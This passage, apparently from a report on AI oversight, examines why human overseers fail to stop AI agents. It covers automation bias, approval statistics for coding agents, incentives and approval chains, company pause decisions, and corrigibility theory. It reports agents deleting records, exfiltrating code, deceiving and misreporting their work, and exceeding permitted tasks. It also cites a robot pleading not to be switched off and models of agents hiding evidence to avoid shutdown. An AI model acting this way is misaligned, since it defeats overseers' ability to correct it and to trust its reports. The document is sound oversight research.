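| The monitor raises no alert while the agent deletes records, and the engineer lets it run. | Omission | Shutdown not given |
| The engineer waits for an alert that comes half an hour late, then ends the run. | Omission | Shutdown given too late |
| The engineer acts on a false alert and ends a healthy instance that is halfway through moving records. | Commission | Shutdown given where it does harm |
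| The agent asks to run a command that would erase the live database, and the engineer approves it unread. | Commission | Permission given where it does harm |
| The monitor recommends letting the agent continue, and the engineer agrees although the record count is falling. | Commission | Shutdown not given |

A missed shutdown can therefore come from either error. If the monitor raised no alert, a better monitor might have prevented it. If the engineer believed a wrong recommendation, showing them the record count first might have helped.

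### Four explanations for one missed deletion

Suppose that at four in the morning the engineer fails to notice the count falling. Automation bias could explain this, but so could three other effects.

Complacency means checking an automated system too seldom because it usually works, typically while other tasks compete for attention. It differs from automation bias, which concerns what people accept rather than where they look. The two overlap, since an engineer who never looks at the count will make omission errors. But people can also make commission errors with the evidence in front of them. Experiments suggest that they may check only part of the evidence, notice that it contradicts the system but discount it, or look at it without taking it in.

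Attention also declines over a long watch, even without an automated aid. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Participants missed more jumps after the first half hour. People also tend to miss things that rarely appear, even at the start of a shift.

| Explanation | Comparison that would reveal it |
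|---|---|
| Automation bias | The same evidence with and without the system's advice |
| Complacency | How often people check a more reliable and a less reliable system |
| Decline over a long watch | The same fault early and late in a shift |
| Rare targets | The same fault when faults are common and when they are rare |

It matters why an overseer misses a fault, because the remedies differ. Shorter shifts help limit the decline in attention over a long watch, but an engineer who has just come on duty may still miss a fault that occurs once a year. Carlucci and colleagues name automation bias in code review among the risks of using agents inside an AI laboratory. A reviewer may also approve a bad change because they are tired or have seen hundreds of good changes in a row.

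### An unreliable aid in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises the results, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design.

Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had a computerised aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

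The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses. For events the aid failed to announce, Skitka counted any response as correct, since it showed that the student had noticed something.

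| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is calculated from the totals.) The aid added about 11.2 correct responses where it worked and removed about 6.2 where it failed. If all errors are equally harmful, the students were better off with the aid. But if errors made when the aid fails are more than 1.8 times as harmful as other errors, they were better off without it. This could easily be true for an overseer, because the event that a monitor misses may be the deletion of a database.

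This experiment measured whether people noticed events and agreed with a computer, not whether they stopped anything. It also did not fully isolate the effect of trusting the aid, because students with the aid had to notice only six in 100 events themselves, while students without it had to notice all of them. The students with the aid may have missed some of those six simply because such events were rare.

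According to Aviation Today, researchers tested pilots on simulated flights in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

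Automation bias caused an unneeded shutdown in that test. It can make an overseer too quick to stop an agent when the monitor gives a false alarm, or too slow when the monitor gives no alarm. The pilots' answers also suggest that surveys of overseers may be misleading, because overseers may describe a careful procedure that they do not follow under pressure.

### Training, expertise and a second person

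Skitka suggested that people use a computer to save effort and share responsibility with it as they would with a teammate. Consistent with this, students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66), and those who thought it often gave wrong directives followed fewer (−0.44). But only 39 students answered the questions about the aid, and they answered after the flights, so their errors may have influenced their answers.

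In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directives, and a second was told that they had to. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside each directive.

Neither a second crew member nor the word on the screen made a detectable difference to either error. Telling students that they must verify did not help either. Those who learned about the errors did better, following an average of 2.6 out of six wrong directives, compared with 3.8 after the standard training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others.

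The finding on pairs may not apply to teams in which the second person has nothing else to do, because the second student had 75 multiplication problems to solve during the flights. That student was in a similar position to an engineer who is supposed to watch an agent while handling other alarms.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them. Expertise may still change which mistakes people make. Wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms, and the less experienced followed the suggestions more often. However, researchers found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

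Seeing an automated aid fail seems to affect people's behaviour more than a run of successes does. This is one argument for planting faults, since an engineer whose agent has worked well for months has not seen it fail.

### Missing what rarely appears

Airport screeners and radiologists also spend most of their time looking at harmless material. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether rarity itself makes people miss things. They asked volunteers to find a target, such as a tool, among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background, and varied how often a target was present. Volunteers missed a far larger share of the targets when targets were rare.

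The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

These figures suggest that detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. An engineer who sees failed tests and small coding mistakes every day may be good at catching them but still miss an agent creating a new access key for itself.

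Professionals miss rare targets too. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. That figure alone does not show how much rarity contributed, because some cancers are hard to see even when cancer is common among the mammograms.

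Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically report fewer real targets but also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they want stronger evidence before they report something and give up the search sooner, which saves time when there is usually nothing to find, so a miss does not necessarily mean that they stopped paying attention. Some misses are hasty answers, and people caught these when experimenters let them correct their last response, so an overseer might benefit from a few seconds to take back an approval.

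### How often people approve an agent's commands

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

These figures measure approval of individual commands. Refusing a command does not stop the agent, which can try something else. The figures also leave out people who have chosen to see fewer prompts. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

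The approval rate also cannot show whether users miss dangerous commands, because almost all commands may be harmless. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

The software that Anthropic now uses to check commands in place of the user blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the software caught but only six (5%) of the 116 it missed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

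This is strong evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but 13.6% may not be the rate in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command, which probably made them less careful. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and it does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the software refused in this experiment, so a high catch rate could partly reflect a tendency to refuse commands of every kind.

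The experiment also does not separate the effect of automation bias from that of the rarity of dangerous commands, since each tester saw only one. The testers' attention seemed to fade, as they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the decline in attention over a long watch, but testers who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may have contained more people who never read the prompts.

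Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in which software checked the commands. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

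Users were much more critical of plans the agent presented for approval, rejecting 39% of them. People may pay more attention to decisions they understand and face less often. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the higher rate does not prove that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) gives another reason to review more than single commands. A user may approve 47 plausible operations one by one and end up with a result that nobody authorised. The harm lies in the combination, as with code changes that reviewers check one at a time. Reviewing the plan first would help if the agent followed it, but the user would also need to compare the result with the plan.

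### Interruptions by experienced users

Interruptions are closer to stopping than refusals are, because the user halts the agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often newer and more experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
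| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it next stops. In the first row, newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. In the second row, newer users had completed about ten.

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in users' strategy as they gain experience. Newer users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, users who approve fewer actions are not necessarily overseeing the agent less.

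The figures fit that interpretation but do not establish it. An agent that runs without approvals may work longer in each turn, which gives the user more time to interrupt. A user who interrupts once an hour will interrupt a larger share of turns if the turns get longer, even without watching more closely. People who complete 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

Why users interrupt the agent matters more than how often. Claude, the model behind the agent, classified 500,000 interruptions for Anthropic. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but most of these reasons have little to do with danger.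 A user who interrupts often could therefore still miss a harmful command, such as one that deletes a database.

The agent also stops by itself to ask questions, and Anthropic found that on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. This is useful when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but it may encourage omission errors. An engineer who is used to these questions may assume that there are no doubtful cases when the agent doesn't ask, even though an agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy would not know to ask.

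### A robot that objects to being switched off

An overseer may also know how to stop a machine but be reluctant to do it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) measured this reluctance in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*. In their laboratory experiment, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

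The robot begged 43 of the participants not to switch it off and said that it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 participants whose robot stayed silent.

People who did switch the robot off waited an average of 10 seconds before trying to if it had objected, and 4.7 seconds if it had not. The delay was longest, at about 14 seconds, when the robot had behaved like a machine before objecting. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of the robot. The objection had no clear effect on how long people with a strongly negative view of robots hesitated.

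Five extra seconds would matter little in a shutdown that takes an hour. The 13 people who never pressed the button are more worrying, but they had no duty to press it, and not pressing it had no bad consequences. Some said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will. Others said they were curious about what it would do next, feared doing something wrong, or had a choice.

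A clear instruction might have changed the result. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an experimenter urged people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. All of them continued to the maximum shock, although they felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot. An engineer whose written procedure requires a shutdown is closer to that situation than one who is free to decide.

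An agent's objection to being stopped can also contain useful information. The robot in the experiment said only that it was afraid, but an agent might reply that it is halfway through moving records and that stopping would lose 100 of them. The engineer then has a reason to check before ending the run. Overseers need to verify factual claims like this against another source, such as the database itself, and need a rule for what to do if they cannot do so in time.

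### When reliance is reasonable

Checking takes time, so it can be rational to trust a system that is usually right. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that reading a command properly takes 30 seconds, and that a careful reader always recognises the danger. Finding one dangerous command then takes about 83 hours on average. Reading every command is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous one would waste more than 83 hours of work.

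An overseer can therefore be right to approve a change to a scratch file without reading it, and should use the time saved to read a command that deletes customer records. Anthropic's finding that users reject many more plans than commands may reflect this kind of choice. But it is hard to explain the testers' results this way, because few refused the dangerous command even though they could have recognised it by reading it. The best defence of the testers is that they had learned from dozens of harmless prompts that reading was not worth the effort, in a setting where a mistake would do them little harm.

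An approval rate doesn't measure how well users catch dangerous commands. Three users could each see 1,000 prompts, 30 of them for dangerous commands, and approve 97%. The first might refuse exactly the 30 dangerous commands. The second might refuse 30 at random and catch about one. The third might refuse 30 harmless commands because of their style and catch none.

To tell these users apart, a company needs to know which commands were dangerous and compare how often each user refused dangerous and harmless ones. A user who refuses both at the same rate is not judging whether commands are dangerous. The company should also record what was on the screen and whether the user opened the details, so that it can distinguish users who ignored relevant information from those who never had it.

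A user who misses some dangerous commands may still be relying on the agent sensibly if those commands could do little damage. The company can test this by changing the conditions. A user with calibrated reliance, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is and how much harm an error could do, will check more after the agent makes mistakes, gains access to a live database, or is replaced by a new version. If the user checks the same amount after all of these changes, habit explains the checking better than a judgment of risk does.

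To identify automation bias, the company would also have to show people the same evidence with and without the agent's recommendation. If engineers recognise a harmful change when they see only the code, but approve it when the agent adds that all tests have passed, the recommendation misled them. If they miss it both times, the problem may be that the code is hard to understand, and telling them to trust the agent less would not help.

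## Incentives, authority and dependence on the agent

An overseer may recognise that an agent is dangerous and still leave it running. Better displays and more careful checking cannot prevent this. The overseer may face a penalty for an unneeded stop, lack the authority to order one, or work for an organisation that cannot manage without the agent.

### When an overseer should stop the agent

Let C be the cost of an unneeded stop, L the loss from a missed one, and *p* the probability that the agent will do harm if it continues. Letting it continue loses *p*L on average, and stopping it loses (1 − *p*)C. Stopping is better when *p*L is greater than (1 − *p*)C, which means when

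*p* > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 99, the overseer should stop the agent once the probability of harm passes 1%. L includes only the loss that a stop can still prevent, so if nine tenths of the damage is already done, L falls to 9.9 and the threshold rises to about 9%. The rule compares stopping now with not stopping at all, which leaves out the option of checking first. If a two-minute check would settle whether to stop, the overseer should usually check first, provided that the agent can do little harm in that time.

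These are losses to the company, and the person deciding may face different ones. Suppose the on-call engineer at the invented software company bears the whole loss from an unneeded stop, because they redo the work and explain the delay, but only 5% of the loss from a missed one. The engineer's own threshold is then 1 / (1 + 0.05 × 99), or about 17%.

The difference matters most when evidence builds up slowly. In the next table, the probability of harm starts at 0.5% and the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), double every hour.

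| Hours since the first sign | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 13.9% |
| 6 | 24.3% |

The company would want the agent stopped after about one hour, but the engineer waits about five hours and 20 minutes. During this delay of 4.3 hours, the odds grow twentyfold, and an agent that acts every 20 seconds takes almost 780 actions. By the time the engineer is indifferent between stopping and continuing, continuing costs the company 20 times as much as stopping.

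Even at a company that punishes missed stops severely, an engineer's expected penalty is only 5% of the full one if managers trace one missed stop in 20 to the person responsible. Unneeded stops are much easier to trace, since somebody gave the command and somebody else lost work.

Harsher penalties for missed stops would lower the engineer's threshold, but would also give staff a reason to hide missed stops. The company could absorb 95% of the cost of unneeded stops, for example by extending deadlines. The engineer would then bear 5% of both costs, and the threshold would return to 1%. Incentives can also make overseers stop the agent too readily. A security officer who answers for every breach but bears only 5% of the cost of an outage would stop the agent when the probability of a breach reached 0.05%.

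Few overseers calculate this way, and the 5% figure is invented. The rule shows the direction in which an incentive biases decisions and how a bias that looks small can result in hours of lost time.

### A shutdown overruled by research managers

Mylius describes a scenario in which a company's team detects an agent trying to send secret code to outsiders. The team is under pressure to finish important research, so it watches the agent more closely instead of shutting down the deployment, and the code gets out. He lists four causes that affect the decision in different ways.

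| Cause | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| Research goals conflict with security rules | A stop costs the people deciding more |
| The team believes that closer monitoring is enough | They underestimate the probability of harm |
| Managers underestimate the damage from a leak | They use too low a value of L |
| Security staff cannot enforce a shutdown | Research managers decide instead |

Better information could correct the second and third causes. Giving it only to the security staff would not help with the fourth, because their threshold has no effect when someone else makes the decision. The security staff would need the authority to act, or the research managers would need to bear more of the loss from a leak.

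Some companies might be right that closer monitoring makes it safe enough to keep the agent running, depending on whether the monitor can block a transfer or only record it. A team that relies on monitoring should be able to say which step of the next attempted transfer the monitor would interrupt.

Mylius adds that overriding the protocol once sets a precedent for putting business priorities first. The precedent would be stronger if the first override happened to cause no leak, since managers could then cite it as a success.

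### Approval chains and shared responsibility

According to Carlucci and colleagues, an overseer may know the safe action but not take it because doing so would have adverse personal or organisational consequences. They link this cause to failures by both the software engineer and the safety team to stop the agent, so moving the stop command from one to the other would not necessarily remove the cause.

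An approval chain can delay stopping an agent even if everyone answers immediately. Suppose that the engineer would stop the agent at a 1% probability of harm, the head of safety at 5% and an executive at 17%. If all three must agree, the agent runs until the probability reaches 17%. Adding a more cautious person to the chain doesn't lower that threshold, because the least cautious person still sets it. If any of the three can stop the agent alone, it stops at 1%, but the company will have more unnecessary stops.

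When several people have the power to stop the agent, each assumes that another will deal with the danger and becomes less vigilant. Carlucci and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Suppose that an engineer working alone would stop 90% of harmful runs. The company then gives a safety team the same power, and the engineer and the team each stop only 60% because they rely on each other. If their misses are independent, together they stop 84% (1 − 0.4²), less than the engineer did alone. Adding the team would help only if each stopped more than about 68%. In practice the threshold is probably higher, because people who read the same alerts tend to miss the same runs.

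Overseers can also get used to a warning. When conditions that once caused concern keep turning out to be harmless, overseers can stop responding to them, even when the danger is real. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and Carlucci and colleagues apply the term to overseers of AI.

Some of this adjustment is sensible, since a warning that is usually false deserves less weight. But by the 3/*n* bound, an engineer with a 1% threshold needs about 300 harmless cases before ignoring the next warning. Someone must also have checked that all of them were harmless and that the agent had not changed in the meantime.

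After a serious missed stop, overseers can become too quick to stop an agent. Carlucci and colleagues list over-correction after an incident as a cause of unneeded stops, and warn that an unneeded stop can erode trust between overseers, which makes people less likely to order or obey the next one. A company could therefore alternate between missed and unneeded stops without anyone deciding to change the threshold for stopping an agent.

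### When people cannot do without the agent

Barrett and colleagues describe overseers who recognise that they should restrict an AI system or take it offline but are unwilling to because they depend on it. The dependence may be economic if the system brings in revenue, operational if essential services would fail without it, or political if powerful investors want it to continue. It can also be psychological, when decision-makers have staked money and reputation on a project and resist evidence that it has gone wrong.

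C, the cost of an unneeded stop, should include the failure of any service that depends on the agent, but not money already spent on the agent, which is gone whether or not the overseer stops it. Suppose the software company's staff have forgotten how to maintain its systems by hand, and C rises from 1 to 20. With L still at 99, the threshold becomes 20/119, or about 17%.

This threshold is the same as the engineer's in the earlier example, but for a different reason. The engineer waited longer than was good for the company, whereas here the company depends on the agent so much that it does better by waiting. Changing the engineer's incentives would therefore not help. The company has to make stopping less disruptive, for example by keeping an older tool available and having staff do some of the work themselves. Customers may still disagree with the company's threshold, because they may bear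 much of the loss if the agent isn't stopped when it should be.

In Barrett and colleagues' example of an agent that flags bomb threats, overseers who depend on the agent keep using its output despite its errors, and so never fix the underlying fault. Dependence can therefore prevent corrections as well as shutdowns.

Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard a deployment with dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown. Their safety constraints require the company to detect such a state and restore its ability to shut the agent down before the agent does any more safety-relevant work. This is hard once a hospital or a payment system relies on that work, because the company cannot suspend it without unacceptable consequences. The constraint is much easier to meet if the company tests a shutdown each time it gives the agent a new duty, while people can still take over.

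### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

AI companies' actions in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence about these pressures, but most of it concerns decisions to train or release models rather than decisions to stop a running agent.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied levels of AI capability to required safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that general commitment.

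Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME much the same about unilateral commitments.

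The stopping rule can express this argument. If pausing alone would prevent only 5% of the harm, because competitors would cause the rest, the threshold is again about 17%, even though the company now cares about the whole loss. Anthropic's argument is stronger, because a pause that left the world less safe would not be worth making at any probability.

The new policy keeps a commitment to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic currently defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

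| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
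| The race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The third row follows from what the policy leaves out, and it covers the situation in which competitive pressure would be strongest. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

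Any developer could make the argument about competitors, and it supports what a company with commercial reasons to continue would already want to do. As a check, the policy requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, to approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those that others create anyway. In this case the additional approvals apply to continuing rather than stopping. But the reports appear every three to six months, so a model may be in use before anyone approves the report that covers it.

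*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself, though he would rather it withdrew a promise openly than broke it quietly.

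This case is good evidence that expected competition can weaken a promise to stop, because Anthropic itself cites competition as the reason. It does not show that Anthropic failed to pause when it should have. The company wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The argument also applies only to dangers that competitors would create anyway. If a company's agent is deleting a customer's database, shutting the agent down prevents all the remaining damage, whatever competitors do.

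### Users get GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model choices. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they were attached to its warmer manner. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

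The speed of the reversal shows how strongly users' dependence on a model can discourage a company from withdrawing it. Users know at once when they lose a model and can complain together, while people harmed by a model may not know that it was the cause or that anyone else had the same experience. A company that listens to complaints will therefore tend to hear more about problems caused by withdrawing a model than about those caused by keeping it in use.

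But OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o as part of a product change, not because it considered the model dangerous. Four months earlier, it had rolled back the sycophantic update, and it did not restore that version. The episode therefore cannot show that OpenAI would restore a model it believed to be harmful. Restoring a model it considered acceptable may simply have been good customer service.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. Such notice lets users move their work elsewhere and makes the withdrawal less disruptive, but an overseer who has to stop a harmful agent immediately cannot give users advance notice.

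### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Rai (2026) gives the company's reasons in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

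Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less "lazy", but that OpenAI had to balance persistence in the face of obstacles against staying within limits. The persistence that makes an agent useful may also lead it to work around a restriction, so the commercial value of this release and its danger were partly linked.

Shelving the model visibly disadvantaged OpenAI, which announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference. This counts against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns. However, the disadvantage was smaller than it might have been, because customers could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* also notes that OpenAI had introduced two other models the week before and promised more soon.

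A mistake was also likely to be unusually damaging. OpenAI had been under scrutiny since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so another incident would have been easy to trace to the company and hard to excuse. In terms of the stopping rule, OpenAI bore more of L than it would have a year earlier. Concern for safety and concern for its reputation were both reasons to shelve the model, and we cannot tell from the decision alone how much each contributed.

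Jain also said that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. It is unclear what the company would do about a model with the same faults if only its own staff used it and customers would not see the misbehaviour. Outsiders also hear about shelved releases but might not hear about those that went ahead over the objections of safety staff. To measure the effect of incentives, an investigator would need to know which requests to stop managers refused as well as which they granted.

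### Calls to slow down together

Rai reports that in September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

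A company can consistently call for a joint slowdown while withdrawing its promise to pause alone. Suppose again that a lone pause costs 1 and prevents 5% of a loss of 99, so that pausing is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above about 17%. If all developers pause together, the pause might prevent the whole loss. It would also cost each of them less, say 0.5, because none would fall behind the others. The threshold then drops to 0.5%. A company that put the probability of harm at 5% would continue alone but pause with the others, without any change in its beliefs or values.

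A company that expected coordination to fail could make the same public call to look responsible while giving up little. The steps it takes without waiting for competitors are more informative. Admitting outside evaluators is one such step, although it requires a far smaller sacrifice than halting a training run, and a pledge to admit them is weaker evidence than having them already at work.

In August, OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so OpenAI had reason to fear falling behind. The pause is a counterexample to the claim, which Semafor attributes to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that no AI company can slow development alone without regulation. The counterexample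 is limited because OpenAI paused only part of its work and resumed some of it within weeks.

OpenAI's decision also fits the stopping rule. Its agents had just broken into another company's systems, and its next model might be capable of worse. Pausing could prevent much of that harm even if no competitor paused, and OpenAI would have borne much of the blame for another attack.

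## How overseer errors bear on corrigibility

An overseer with good information, clear authority and no reason to hesitate can still fail to stop an agent that does not respond to commands. Corrigibility researchers try to design agents that do respond. Their results also depend on assumptions about the person giving the command, and overseers who approve commands without reading them or dismiss alerts often do not meet those assumptions.

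### What a corrigible agent has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They list four minimum requirements for such an agent. The right-hand column relates each to the overseer's control loop.

| What the agent must do | What this protects |
|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off | The agent's response to a command |
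| Not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers | The overseer's feedback |
| Tend to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report the damage | The path that the command takes, and feedback about that path |
| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates other agents | The response to later commands |

Of the requirements for corrigibility, only the ban on deception and the duty to report a broken safety measure help keep the overseer accurately informed. An agent can follow both and still misinform the overseer, for example if it mistakes a live database for a test copy and honestly reports that it has removed some test records.

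The list does not require the overseer to be right. The definition refers to what the creators regard as corrective, so an agent at Knight Capital that removed the working code when told to would have counted as corrigible.

Soares and colleagues argue that most agents would not behave this way by default. They consider agents that maximise a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Such an agent can usually score higher if it keeps running. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, and some, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with staying switched on. This weakens the claim that nearly every agent would resist shutdown, but a designer still has to make sure a particular agent has such goals and gives them enough weight.

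An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can lower this chance to 10% by hiding evidence or raise it to 90% by doing something alarming. Either step takes effort, which reduces the value of continuing to 9.

| Reward for shutting down | Value of doing neither | Value of hiding evidence | Value of causing alarm |
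|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent's reward for being shut down is 2, less than the value of continuing, it does best by hiding evidence that would lead its programmers to press the shutdown button, so they fail to stop it when they should. If the reward is 20, more than the value of continuing, the agent does best by alarming them into pressing the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do real harm to alarm them. Only a reward equal to the value of continuing removes both incentives, an approach researchers call utility indifference.

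Indifference helps the overseer less than it seems to. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that an indifferent agent need not ensure it receives correct instructions, keep a shutdown mechanism working, or avoid creating agents that ignore commands. Although it has no reason to mislead the engineer, it also has no reason to tell them anything useful.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

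Carey and Everitt replace part of the informal list with definitions that include the human. In their model, the agent acts, the human sees some information and decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent then decides how to respond. *H* = 0 means the human requests a shutdown, and *S* = 0 means the agent and any agents it has created have shut down. *U* is the value of the outcome to the human, where zero is neutral.

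| Property | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | P(*S* = 0 given do(*H* = 0)) = 1 | If the human requests a shutdown, it always happens. |
| Vigilance | If E[*U* given *I*] < E[*U* after shutdown, given *I*], then *H* = 0 | The human requests a shutdown whenever the information *I* available to them makes continuing worse on average. |
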